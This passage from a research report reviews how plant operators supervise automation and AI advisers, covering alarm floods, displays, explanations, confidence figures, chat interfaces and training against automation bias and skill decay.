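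Their new experiments at Halden test operators one at a time on a simulator of a small modular reactor. In the example scenario, the automation works toward its own targets without detecting faults in the plant, masks those faults from the operator, and has parts that work against each other. The researchers want to find out whether systemic failures cause trouble for operators before testing ways to help. Skraaning presented the work, part of a programme running to 2026, in October 2024 but gave no results.

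### Recent evidence on manual control

The newest simulator studies cover only part of this question. Watkins and colleagues, who compared management by consent with management by exception, also found that people's general attitude to automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they used it. But both arrangements left a lot to the automation, and the main findings are about speed, workload and trust rather than recovery after a failure.

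The formaldehyde experiment came closer to a real takeover, because participants had to step in when an automatic controller failed. Nearly all coped with the failed pressure controller, but many did not cope with the failed temperature controller and its flood of alarms. The difference suggests that even people with under an hour of training may be able to take over a single loop, as long as they can see what has failed and have little else to deal with.

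But every group in that experiment started with the same automatic controllers, so the results cannot show whether more automation beforehand would have made the takeover harder. The participants also knew they were there to deal with faults and waited minutes for one, while an operator supervising an AI controller may wait months.

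## Displays, alarms and explanations

When operators have to take over, displays affect how quickly they see what has failed, and alarms affect how much else they have to attend to. Operators who supervise AI also need to see what the software is doing and judge whether to trust it. Designers know much less about how to show what the software is doing than about how to show the state of the plant.

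### Flow in and flow out at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped liquid into a distillation tower without sending enough of it out to storage. The tower overfilled, and the explosions that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes a tower whose level reading fell from 97% to 78% in just over three hours while the real level rose. About 16 minutes before the explosions, the reading was equivalent to 7.9 feet of liquid, but the liquid stood at 158 feet. The level transmitter covered only the bottom of the tower and was wrongly calibrated.

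The console operator had reasons to believe the reading. Levels were supposed to fall as the tower heated up. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded at about 8 feet, and its silence seemed to confirm that the level had dropped. Nobody running the unit knew what level would set that alarm off. The sight glass on the tower was too dirty to use as another check.

The flows could have exposed the contradiction, because the contents of any vessel obey a simple rule:

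change in contents = flow in − flow out

If 60 tonnes an hour enter a tower and 10 leave, it gains 50 tonnes an hour, whatever the level gauge shows. If the reading falls, an instrument is wrong or liquid is escaping somewhere. At Texas City, the control system showed the flow in and the flow out on separate screens and did not calculate the difference. The operator would have had to remember one number, open the other screen and subtract.

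The CSB points to the same gap in the 1994 explosions at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The screens showed sections of the plant in detail but gave no overview or material balance. HSE recommended adding an overview and, where appropriate, a balance. The supervisors at Buncefield could not compare flow with level either.

A balance on the screen might not have prevented the Texas City accident. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was running three units. BP assessed that those units took 10.5 hours of work per shift in steady operation, and the restart added to that. The supervisor had left for a family emergency, and no one with experience of the unit took over. An operator that tired and busy can overlook a number, but an imbalance shown on the screen takes less effort to notice than one the operator has to calculate from two screens.

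### Overviews, colour and trends

NOVA Chemicals tried to make such problems easier to see when it expanded its site at Joffre, Alberta. *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (Errington, DeMaere and Wade, 2005) describes a console with four screens along the top that always show the state of the operator's whole area, and screens below that show one unit in increasing detail. The overview is meant to stop operators from concentrating on one part of the plant while trouble develops in another.

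Two other features complement the overview. The displays use colour mostly for abnormal conditions, whereas the site's older screens showed setpoints in white, measurements in cyan and valve outputs in yellow even when nothing was wrong, so a red alarm stood out less. The new console also puts trends, which are graphs of recent readings, next to the controls. A trend shows whether a drum level of 48% is steady, recovering or about to fall below its limit.

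In 2004 the company compared the two designs on high-fidelity simulators. According to Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006), ten professional operators used the older displays and 11 used the new ones. The results were:

| Measure | Older displays | New displays |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per scenario | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Scenarios completed | 70.0% | 95.5% |
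| Upsets detected early | 10.0% | 47.7% |

The percentages cover four scenarios and correspond to 28 of 40 attempts completed with the older displays and 42 of 44 with the new ones. Early detection rose from 4 of 40 attempts to 21 of 44. These are large differences for professionals working on realistic simulators of their own plants.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The four scenarios may not be typical of the nine that each operator faced. The two groups also came from different ethylene plants. One plant was about 20 years newer, and its operators had trained extensively on simulators before it opened. The researchers tested operators' plant knowledge and recorded their experience to compare the groups, but they could not assign operators to plants at random. NOVA and the industry consortium that developed the design paid for the research. The study tested all the features together,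 so it can't show how much restrained colour contributes without the overview and the trends.

### Drawing the physics

A trend graph shows how one measurement is changing, but the operator must work out how it relates to the others. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, displays these relationships on the screen. "Ecological" refers to the operator's work environment. Designers begin with the plant's purposes and the physical laws that constrain it, such as the conservation of mass and energy, and work down to the pumps and valves. They then choose shapes that visibly change when the readings become inconsistent with each other.

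In the hidden leak described under takeovers, the controller opens the inlet valve to replace the lost water, so an ordinary diagram shows a level of 50% and nothing looks wrong. An ecological display might instead draw the inflow and the measured outflow as two bars with a line joining their tops. The line is horizontal when the flows match. If 60 cubic metres an hour enter and 50 leave through the meter, the line slopes even though the level is steady. Either the missing 10 cubic metres an hour are leaking out or an instrument is wrong.

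Ordinary screens and alarms tend to cover only the faults that designers thought of. This display can reveal the leak even if nobody predicted it, because mass is conserved whatever the fault. But the method needs enough meters to calculate a balance, and the display alone cannot show whether the problem is in the pipe or a meter.

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested ecological displays with six licensed crews on a full-scope simulator of the type of nuclear plant the crews worked in. The displays covered only the steam and turbine side, so the results concern one operator from each crew. Each operator used three designs: a computerised copy of the original wall panels, an improved version with small trend graphs, and the ecological displays. The operators trained for about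 seven hours over two days, then faced six scenarios, only three of which plant procedures covered.

An expert awarded points for desirable actions, both in the five to ten minutes before the first alarm and in the longer period after it. The ecological displays clearly helped only with noticing an unanticipated event before the alarm. This interaction between display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (F = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. Display type had no significant effect overall (p = 0.41).

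This result is encouraging because early detection of a surprise is arguably where operators most need help, but it is also fragile. Each operator faced each combination of display and scenario type once, so every average comes from six scores. Ecological design should also have helped operators solve the unfamiliar problems after the alarm, but it did not. Lau and colleagues adjusted the scores for reported workload, which would remove any benefit that came from making the work easier.

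Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, found broader benefits with professional operators on a petrochemical simulator. Operators with ecological displays finished trials faster and took fewer control actions than those with the plant's existing displays. They diagnosed faults better only when the ecological displays also included information about their tasks. A mass balance can show that something is wrong without showing what to do about it. Both experiments support adding ecological displays to a console, but neither shows that they should replace diagrams and procedures.

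### How many alarms an operator can handle

Good displays help operators find trouble early, but during an upset operators have to divide their attention between the displays and the alarms. According to HSE, staff at Milford Haven faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the accident.

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the usual alarm limits from the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and the British industry guide EEMUA 191. In steady operation, each console should average about one alarm every ten minutes. An alarm flood begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in a flood.

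Real plants have often been far above these limits. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) sets the EEMUA recommendations beside figures from industry:

| Measure | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Average standing alarms | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

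A standing alarm is one whose cause has not gone away. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. But the steady-state limit is achievable. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) found that about a third of 37 refinery and petrochemical consoles met it, and roughly another quarter had one to two alarms every ten minutes.

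The limit of one alarm every ten minutes comes from an estimate of the work involved. IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the measurement return to normal. Reading an alarm might take five seconds, and working out its cause might take a minute. The work that arrives in ten minutes would then be:

| Alarms in 10 minutes | Just reading them | Finding each cause | Full response to each |
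|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 50 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 180 | 15 minutes | 3 hours | 30 hours |

The operator cannot read all 180 alarms at the petrochemical peak. The last column overstates the work, because one fault can set off dozens of alarms and one response may clear them, but the operator first has to find that fault among the alarms. Acknowledging an alarm silences it but changes nothing in the plant. *OperAItor* (2026), a system of language-model agents for handling chemical plant faults, treats the underlying condition as the thing to fix, rather than each alarm as a separate problem.

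An average alarm rate doesn't show whether the alarms came in a flood. A console could average one alarm every ten minutes over a day and still receive all 144 within an hour. Even a plant that meets the 1% limit can spend about seven hours a month in floods, long enough for several serious upsets.

### Reducing the flood

Some alarms repeat because a measurement hovers around its limit. If an alarm starts at 85 °C and the reading wobbles between 84.8 and 85.2 °C, the alarm will start and clear repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. The usual fix is hysteresis, a gap between the value that starts the alarm and the value that clears it. With a gap of 2 °C, the alarm still starts at 85 °C but clears only below 83 °C, so the operator gets one alarm. The alarm also stays on a little longer after a real problem is over.

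Engineers usually start by fixing the ten or so alarms that sound most often. This soon reduces the daily nuisance, but these may not be the alarms that sound in large numbers during a plant upset. To reduce those, a team has to review the whole list and decide which alarms the plant needs, what each one is for and how urgent it is. The guidelines suggest that about 80% of the alarms that sound should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

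Prioritising alarms can make a flood of them manageable. If 5% of alarms are high priority, a flood of 180 contains nine of them. At a minute each, the operator can find the causes of all nine within the ten minutes. In a real upset, the share of high-priority alarms may be larger. The operator would also have to ignore the other 171 alarms, which nobody in the formaldehyde experiment managed to do.

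Suppression keeps an alarm from reaching the operator. Operators can shelve a nuisance alarm for a limited time, and engineers can program the system to suppress alarms that follow from something the operator already knows. When a feedwater pump trips, the resulting low-flow and low-pressure alarms add little, so the system might show only the trip and the falling drum level. The low-flow alarm becomes important again as soon as the standby pump starts, because continued suppression would hide that pump's failure to deliver water.

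*Principles for alarm systems design*, a Norwegian guide, calls for a set of key alarms, including every important safety alarm, that remain visible and usable even during an alarm overload. It also describes aggregated alarms, which combine several basic alarms into one that describes the state of a whole system. For such details, Britain's Health and Safety Executive refers designers to NUREG-0700, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for reviewing control room interfaces.

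An AI early warning that sounds or flashes takes the operator's attention just as an alarm does. A plant should count both, because if it counts only alarms, it can meet its target while the total number of interruptions rises.

### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

Alarms and overviews show the state of the plant, but operators who supervise automation also need to know what the automation is doing. Designers disagree about how much of this to show, and they use the word "transparency" for opposite things, as Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*. It can mean either "seeing into" the automation, so that people can observe its goals, actions and limits, or "seeing through" it, so that people work directly on the task and hardly notice the automation.

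Electronic stability control in cars is a successful example of seeing through, because it corrects a skid by itself and drivers do not need to follow how. The same approach failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing left MCAS out of the crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. In the two fatal accidents, bad sensor data triggered MCAS, and the pilots fought a system they could not see or understand.

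Boeing had assumed that MCAS would fail safely and that pilots would never need to deal with it. Designing automation so that operators see through it, without having to notice it, depends on that assumption. The assumption does not hold for a level controller in a chemical plant, because the operator takes over when the controller reaches its limit.

A control room may contain hundreds of controllers and interlocks, and Skraaning and colleagues expect that displaying the workings of all of them would overload operators. They cite a 2009 simulator experiment in which the extra information distracted people from their main tasks.

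### Three experiments with licensed crews

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on seeing-into transparency with licensed crews on full-scope nuclear simulators. The first two made component-level automation visible, including controllers, interlocks, protections and automatic programs. For example, if a pump will not start, such a display could show which interlock is blocking it. The third tested software that took over the steps of a procedure and was represented as an agent on separate displays.

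Crews performed better with transparent displays in the first two experiments but not in the third. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore recommend transparency for component-level automation but warn against assuming that it works for automation that acts as an agent.

The experiments do not show why the results differed. Location may matter, because an interlock can appear on the diagram next to the pump it blocks, where the operator is already looking, while a separate agent display is one more place to check. A sequence of decisions may also be harder to show than the state of a valve. The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the way it was displayed, so it cannot separate these explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to show the same procedure automation both on the diagram and on a separate display.

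An AI controller is more like the procedure software than like an interlock, so the benefits found in the first two experiments are weak evidence that a window full of information about an AI agent would help.

### A popular model with a weak record

The best-known guide to what an agent should display is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues developed for military systems. It has three levels. At the first, the software shows its goals and actions. At the second, it also shows its reasoning, and at the third, it adds the outcomes it predicts.

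For the chemical reactor that is running too warm, the first level might be "cutting the feed by a tenth to bring the temperature back to 80 °C". The second might add that the cooling valve is unusually far open for the current feed, which suggests deposits on the jacket wall. The third would predict 80 °C in 12 minutes. The prediction helps the operator check the diagnosis, because a temperature still at 82 °C after 12 minutes is evidence against it.

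The model is sensible as a list of things to consider, but experiments have given it little support. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the published tests in 2020. Performance sometimes improved with more transparency, though not steadily from one level to the next. Workload mostly did not change significantly. Trust sometimes rose as predicted, but in one study only in part of the data. Situation awareness improved slightly in one experiment and did not improve in another, and three others did not report on it.

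The meaning of each level also varied between experiments, so information classed as second-level in one display might be classed differently in another. The mixed results are therefore hard to interpret, because some displays may have been poor versions of the model. All the tests used military tasks. A designer can still use the three levels as a checklist, but has no good evidence that a display with all three will improve an operator's understanding of a plant.

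### When explanations help and when they persuade

Explaining AI software is harder than explaining an interlock. An interlock follows a rule that engineers wrote, such as "do not start the pump if the suction valve is closed", whereas a neural network's diagnosis comes from thousands or millions of learned numbers. Engineers can either use a simpler model that people can follow or keep the complex one and produce a simplified account of each result. That account is quick to read, but it may leave out whatever caused a mistake.

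An explanation can improve average results and still make wrong advice more dangerous. Suppose an adviser gives 90 correct diagnoses and 10 wrong ones. With no explanation, operators accept 72 of the correct ones and reject six of the wrong ones. Two kinds of explanation might change this as follows:

| Explanation | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
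| None | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 78 |
| Persuasive | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 83 |
| Helps with checking | 81 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 89 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of good decisions from 78 to 83, so it would look like a success in a trial that measured only the total. But it also doubles the number of wrong diagnoses that operators follow, from four to eight. Researchers have to report the results for wrong advice separately to tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

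In some published studies, transparency seems to persuade people more than it informs them. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), greater transparency led people to check the automation less but did not make their decisions more accurate. The paper presents the reduced checking as a benefit because it saves time, but in a chemical plant it could encourage automation bias.

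Dutta and colleagues, who study how AI can help astronauts diagnose faults, obtained more favourable results. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people diagnosed anomalies with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Each completed one session with explanations and one without. With explanations, people performed better, trusted the agent more, were more confident in their answers and reported better situation awareness.

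The agent's accuracy affected how well people performed but had no significant effect on their trust. If trust does not depend on accuracy, explanations that increase trust could lead people to overtrust a poor agent. With only about ten people at each level of accuracy, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on trust.

A second experiment, reported in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), used simulated spacecraft faults and an agent called Daphne. It compared basic explanations, which described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, with advanced ones, which gave numbers and detailed reasons. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the advanced explanations helped most in those cases. This is a good argument for giving more detail on uncertain diagnoses. The experiment did not separate the effect of the numbers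 from that of the reasons, though, and its results may not apply to a refinery upset, where operators also have to deal with alarms and radio calls from the field.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that extra information on the display improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. This seems to conflict with the suggestion, from the meta-analysis of takeovers, that AI should analyse a fault but leave the operator to choose the response. The two can both be right, because the meta-analysis concerned people's performance after automation fails, and the display experiment concerned their performance while using it.

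One of the cheapest measures is to tell operators beforehand which information an aid uses, which needs no extra display. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested this in a simulated task in which people had to keep ships from colliding. Telling them which information the aid used made them follow it more and perform better. Control room operators could likewise be told that a pump adviser uses the valve position and the flow but not vibration. If a field operator then reported a rattling pump, the control room operators would know that the advice did not take the rattle into account.

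This suggests that the most useful explanations give operators something they can check. If the adviser diagnoses a failing feedwater pump "because the drum level is falling", the explanation doesn't help the operator rule out a burst tube, which would also lower the level. If it instead lists reduced flow as an expected sign of a failing pump, the operator can see that the flow is higher than normal and reject the diagnosis. Even so, highlighted data did little to protect the nurses from misleading predictions.

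### Confidence displays

A confidence figure is a shorter way to warn operators about doubtful advice. It is well calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the diagnoses labelled "70% confident" are right. An operator could then accept a 98% diagnosis quickly and spend more time on a 60% one.

Pharmer and colleagues tested confidence estimates in a second experiment and found no benefit. People who see a figure of 60% know that the advice may be wrong, but they can't tell from the figure whether it is. If they reject more low-confidence advice, they will avoid some mistakes but also reject some correct diagnoses.

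A diagnostic model's confidence figure is least reliable for faults the model has not learned, which is when operators need it most. If a model has learned five faults and the plant has a sixth, it may divide its confidence among the five and report 95% for the one that looks most similar. In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee add a second check for nuclear diagnosis. One model identifies the fault, a calculation shows which readings most influenced the diagnosis, and a second model uses that pattern to classify the diagnosis as trustworthy or not. This could catch a diagnosis that relied on the wrong readings. However, the second model is also trained on examples, so it might be wrong about an unfamiliar fault too.

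Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose a display that combines confidence with evidence. The top diagnosis is always visible. Operators can open a list of alternatives with their confidence levels, the readings that contributed to each one and the trends of those readings. The display also shows whether the sensors seem sound, whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the matching procedure, and how much time remains before the reactor trips.

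For the failing pump, Cho and Lee's interface might list a pump fault at 62%, a burst tube at 25% and a faulty level sensor at 13%. The operator can see that there are serious alternatives, which readings would distinguish between them, and whether there is time to check those readings. The design addresses several weaknesses of showing only a percentage, but Cho and Lee only designed and built the interface. A simulator trial would be needed to test whether operators reject more wrong diagnoses with it.

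### Chat during an upset

Language models have made chat an obvious way to present all this information. An operator could ask why the drum level is falling and get an answer in ordinary words. Chat works well for finding a procedure on a quiet night, when the operator has time to check the source, but it has several problems during an upset.

Asking a question by chat takes time. Typing it might take 20 seconds, waiting for the answer 10, and reading 150 words another 36 at a normal speed. In the example of the leaking tank, an operator who noticed the problem when the level reached 44% had one minute to spare before the trip. The 66-second chat would use up all of that minute, unless the answer shortened the 90 seconds the operator needed to understand the leak.

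The operator also has to know what to ask. An operator who has not noticed the valve creeping open will not ask about it, but a fixed overview shows the valve to anyone who looks. Messages also have no fixed layout. The answer about the pump moves up the screen as new messages arrive and, as Hildebrandt warns, may already be out of date, while a mimic diagram keeps the pump in the same place and updates its reading.

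A shared display lets everyone in the control room see what the operator sees. A supervisor can't as easily follow an operator's private conversation with an AI assistant. Two crew members might also phrase the same question differently and get different answers, then have to work out which to believe while the alarms continue.

Software that uses a language model to rearrange the screen would avoid the typing but could create similar confusion. *When Interfaces Adapt* (Öberg, 2026), a master's thesis, draws on interviews with eight operators and a review of research on adaptive displays for industries such as oil and gas. It recommends that such displays change only in limited and predictable ways, keep information in stable positions and leave the operator in control. Six designers tried these principles in a workshop and found them easiest to apply to familiar jobs such as alarm handling.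 The principles fit how experienced operators use a console, since they look for a reading where they last saw it, but no operator has yet used a working prototype based on them.

There is still no direct evidence on the use of chat during upsets. A simulator study could give crews the same AI diagnosis during an alarm flood, half of them through a chat window and half on a fixed panel. The diagnosis would be wrong in some trials, and the researchers would need to record how many crews found the evidence against it and how long each took.

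## Training operators to supervise

A good display can show an operator the evidence against a wrong diagnosis, but the operator has to know which readings to look for. Operators also need to practice skills that automation leaves them few chances to use. Experiments show that people check automation more carefully after seeing it fail, though mostly for the kind of failure they saw.

### What supervisors have to learn

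Supervisors need to know the plant, as manual operators did, and also recognise when the software is working outside its limits. For example, an AI adviser might be trained to detect a failing feedwater pump using records of a boiler running steadily at high load. During a start-up, low flow and odd valve positions are normal, but the adviser may wrongly report a pump fault. An operator who knows that the training records left out start-ups has a reason to doubt the report.

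Operators need independent readings to check the adviser's diagnosis. If the adviser used the flow meter, looking at the same meter again shows only whether the software read it correctly. The operator could instead look at the pump motor's current or send a field operator to listen to the pump. Three of the alarms at Buncefield depended on the same gauge, although they looked like separate protections.

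Operators also have to take over tasks they rarely do by hand. Advanced process control makes this harder because it moves several settings together. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* points out that a modern distributed control system can have thousands of variables spread over hundreds of displays, and that operators have to follow how these variables affect each other. For example, an operator who puts the feedwater valve in manual needs to know whether the software is still changing the fuel.

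### Three Mile Island

Nuclear plants adopted realistic simulator training after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor was losing cooling water, but the operators did not recognise this despite the alarms, and about 40% of the fuel melted.

*The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes training simulators before the Three Mile Island accident as uncommon and often too general. Some did not match the control rooms they were supposed to represent, and trainees got little practice with abnormal events. After the accident, the NRC required each plant to have its own simulator and each operator to pass a simulator examination to be licensed. Teamwork and abnormal and emergency scenarios became standard parts of training. Operators also learned to protect core cooling first, whatever alarms were sounding.

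Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) say in *What should I do now?* that the chemical industry has no comparable standard for refresher training. In both industries, simulators for plants that use AI also need to reproduce the AI, because otherwise they cannot show operators how it fails. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that operators will still need simulator training with both equipment and automation failures after AI is introduced.

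### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Bahner and colleagues tested whether seeing failures in training works better than a warning alone. Their engineering students first learned to find and repair faults by hand in AutoCAMS, the simulated space capsule. In a second session, they practised with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail. It worked perfectly for half the students. For the rest, it missed two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had caught.

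The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. The results were:

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and two missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
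| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Training that included faults the aid missed made a large difference the first time the aid missed one afterwards. By the second miss, the group trained without such faults had learned the same lesson from its own mistake. In a plant, the first missed fault might cause an accident, so it is better for operators to learn on a simulator that the aid can miss faults.

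The training did not make students less likely to follow the aid's wrong diagnosis. Both groups opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. The training had taught students to look for faults when the aid reported none, but not to doubt its diagnoses.

An earlier experiment by the same research group, with 24 participants, found the reverse. Participants who received wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard a warning, but they did not check the plant any more often when the aid reported no fault. In the pasteurisation experiments, by contrast, distrust of one function of a pump spread to its other functions. The AutoCAMS students may have found it easier to treat raising an alarm and making a diagnosis as separate functions.

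The same pattern appeared when researchers waited a week between training and testing. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with automatic fault repair. The automation was fully reliable for some, misdiagnosed faults for others, and missed faults for the rest. In the three-hour test, everyone encountered both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Trust differed between the groups after training, but the differences disappeared during the test, which suggests that recent experience with the automation soon outweighs the level of trust formed in training.

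People who have experienced a failure of an automated function seem less likely to be misled when the same function fails again. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, gives an earlier account of the experiment with 88 students described under wrong advice. One early wrong diagnosis made people much less likely to follow a later one. The early failure came at the start of the session and the last one no more than about two hours later, so the experiment cannot show whether the protection lasts for months.

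*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The AutoCAMS results support the conclusion about instructions, since students followed wrong diagnoses even though the researchers had warned them. Training did reduce particular errors in those results, but it did not eliminate them. A plant should therefore train operators on a failure of each function they rely on, and still expect some operators to follow bad advice.

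### Familiar and unfamiliar faults

Operators also need to diagnose the plant's own faults, including some they have never practised. Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues, in *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, compared three ways of teaching this to 40 students, using an earlier version of the space-capsule simulation without the diagnostic aid:

- **Drill and practice**: students repeated the steps for each of five faults, with five exercises per fault.
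- **Emphasis-shift training**: students concentrated on either keeping the plant stable or finding the fault, and the instructor switched the emphasis between exercises. They had three exercises per fault.
- **Emphasis-shift and situation awareness training**: the instructor also froze the simulation, asked what a reading meant and what to do next, and then discussed the answers.

All three courses took about the same time. The researchers tested the students immediately, two weeks later and six weeks later, on both practised and new faults. Averaged over the three tests, the percentages of wrong diagnoses were:

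| Training | Practised faults | New faults |
|---|---|---|
| Drill and practice | 35% | 48% |
| Emphasis shift | 47% | 43% |
| Emphasis shift and situation awareness | 53% | 47% |

Drill helped with the practised faults but not with new ones. The advantage was greatest straight after training, when the drill group got 22% wrong and the other two groups got 40% and 50% wrong. Part of this advantage may come from the drill group having done more exercises.

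The averages give little support to Burkolter and colleagues' conclusion that adding situation awareness training helped students diagnose new faults. Students with that training did better on new faults than on practised ones, but on new faults they were hardly better than the drill group. After six weeks they got 36% wrong, compared with 46% for the drill group, but immediately after training they had done worse than that group. Each group had only 13 or 14 people, and the effect of training on accuracy did not differ significantly between fault types at the usual 5% level. The training also did not improve measured situation awareness.

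The "new" faults were also less surprising than an unforeseen fault would be, because students could consult a manual during the tests. The manual described 16 faults, so it probably covered most of the ones they had not practised, whereas the hardest fault in a plant may be one that no manual describes.

Burkolter and colleagues suggest teaching the basic procedures by drill first and adding situation awareness training later, when the procedures take less attention. This order is sensible, but they did not test it.

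### How quickly skills fade

Operators may perform some manual procedures, such as starting up a unit, only once every few years. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, measured how much of such a procedure people forget in two weeks. They trained 240 engineering students, 80 in each of three experiments, to start a simulated waste water plant. The basic procedure has 13 steps, such as opening a valve to a set flow and waiting for a tank to fill before opening the next valve. A successful start produces purified gas, which Frank and Kluge measured in litres.

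One experiment used a fixed sequence. In another, the last steps depended on a temperature reading, and in the third, students had to carry out a second short sequence at the same time. A week after training, a quarter of the students in each experiment had no refresher. The others practised the start-up four times with a manual, performed it once as a test, or rehearsed it through written exercises without running the plant. A week later, everyone tried the start-up again without help. The average output was:

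| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Steps depend on a reading | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 litres | 19 litres | 44 litres |
| Written exercises | 113 litres | 1 litre | 157 litres |
| One test run | 135 litres | 160 litres | 159 litres |
| Four practice runs | 207 litres | 106 litres | 294 litres |

The students without a refresher had produced 337, 396 and 490 litres after training, so their output fell by 75% to 95%. This exaggerates how much they forgot, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best run after training with the first attempt two weeks later, and one mistake near the end of a start-up could reduce the output to almost nothing. Mistakes are a better measure of the loss. On the fixed sequence, students without a refresher made 11% of the possible mistakes after training and 53% two weeks later. For students given practice runs, the figure rose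 only from 20% to 26%.

Practice runs led to clearly higher output than a single test run only when students had to manage two sequences at once. When the steps depended on a reading, students who had practised made fewer mistakes (35% of those possible, compared with 60%), but their gas output did not differ significantly. Students who practised also had four attempts instead of one. The written exercises are cheap but barely helped with this procedure, so a plant should be cautious about using a quiz to refresh operators' skills for takeovers that require judgement.

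These students had about two hours of training, so they probably forgot faster than an experienced operator would. But German researchers also found skill decay in chemical and pharmaceutical production, where they interviewed 21 people and surveyed 210. Its consequences were mostly economic, though some incidents could also affect workers. The abilities people needed in such situations included running the plant by hand and staying calm and curious.

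Stress affects some of these skills more than others. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019), 76 students learned the fixed start-up sequence and returned two weeks later to repeat it. Before the second attempt, some sat through a mock job interview and counted backwards in steps of 17 in front of two unfriendly assessors. The stress did not reduce their output, but they did worse at a side task, checking a tank level every 50 seconds. In an upset, a supervisor may similarly carry out a well-known procedure correctly but miss a change elsewhere in the plant.

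Vogel and colleagues tested refresher training with people whose work was closer to that of plant operators. They had 24 trainee chemical technicians practise emergencies in virtual reality and found fewer errors and faster responses. Short team exercises at work with 45 people also had promising results. Neither study involved operators supervising AI.

### Can AI make a novice perform like a veteran?

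Companies that sell AI for control rooms say it can give newer staff the benefit of a veteran's knowledge. This is plausible as long as the AI's advice is right. The AutoCAMS students with a working aid diagnosed almost every fault after a day of training.

An operator's experience should matter most when the AI's advice is wrong, but average accuracy can hide this. Suppose an AI adviser diagnoses 950 of 1,000 faults correctly, and a novice and a veteran both accept all 950 diagnoses. The veteran catches 30 of the 50 wrong ones and the novice catches 10, and each finds the real fault in the cases they catch. Their overall accuracy looks similar, at 98% for the veteran and 96% for the novice, even though the novice makes twice as many mistakes, 40 compared with 20.

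The veteran in this example learned by diagnosing faults without AI. A novice who starts with the AI adviser may never get that practice, and after ten years could still lack the veteran's skill. Refresher training restores skills people once had, but this operator would have to learn them for the first time. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a research review, notes that little is known about what limits skill decay in such workplaces. There is even less evidence about skills that people never developed.

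AI could also help novices learn if they use it as a tutor. A trainee could write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, then compare the two and look for the instrument reading that distinguishes them. The trainee still practises diagnosis and also gets quick feedback, though the feedback will be wrong whenever the AI is. This would take too long in a fast upset, but would suit a simulator or a slow drift on a quiet shift.

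### New courses and simulators

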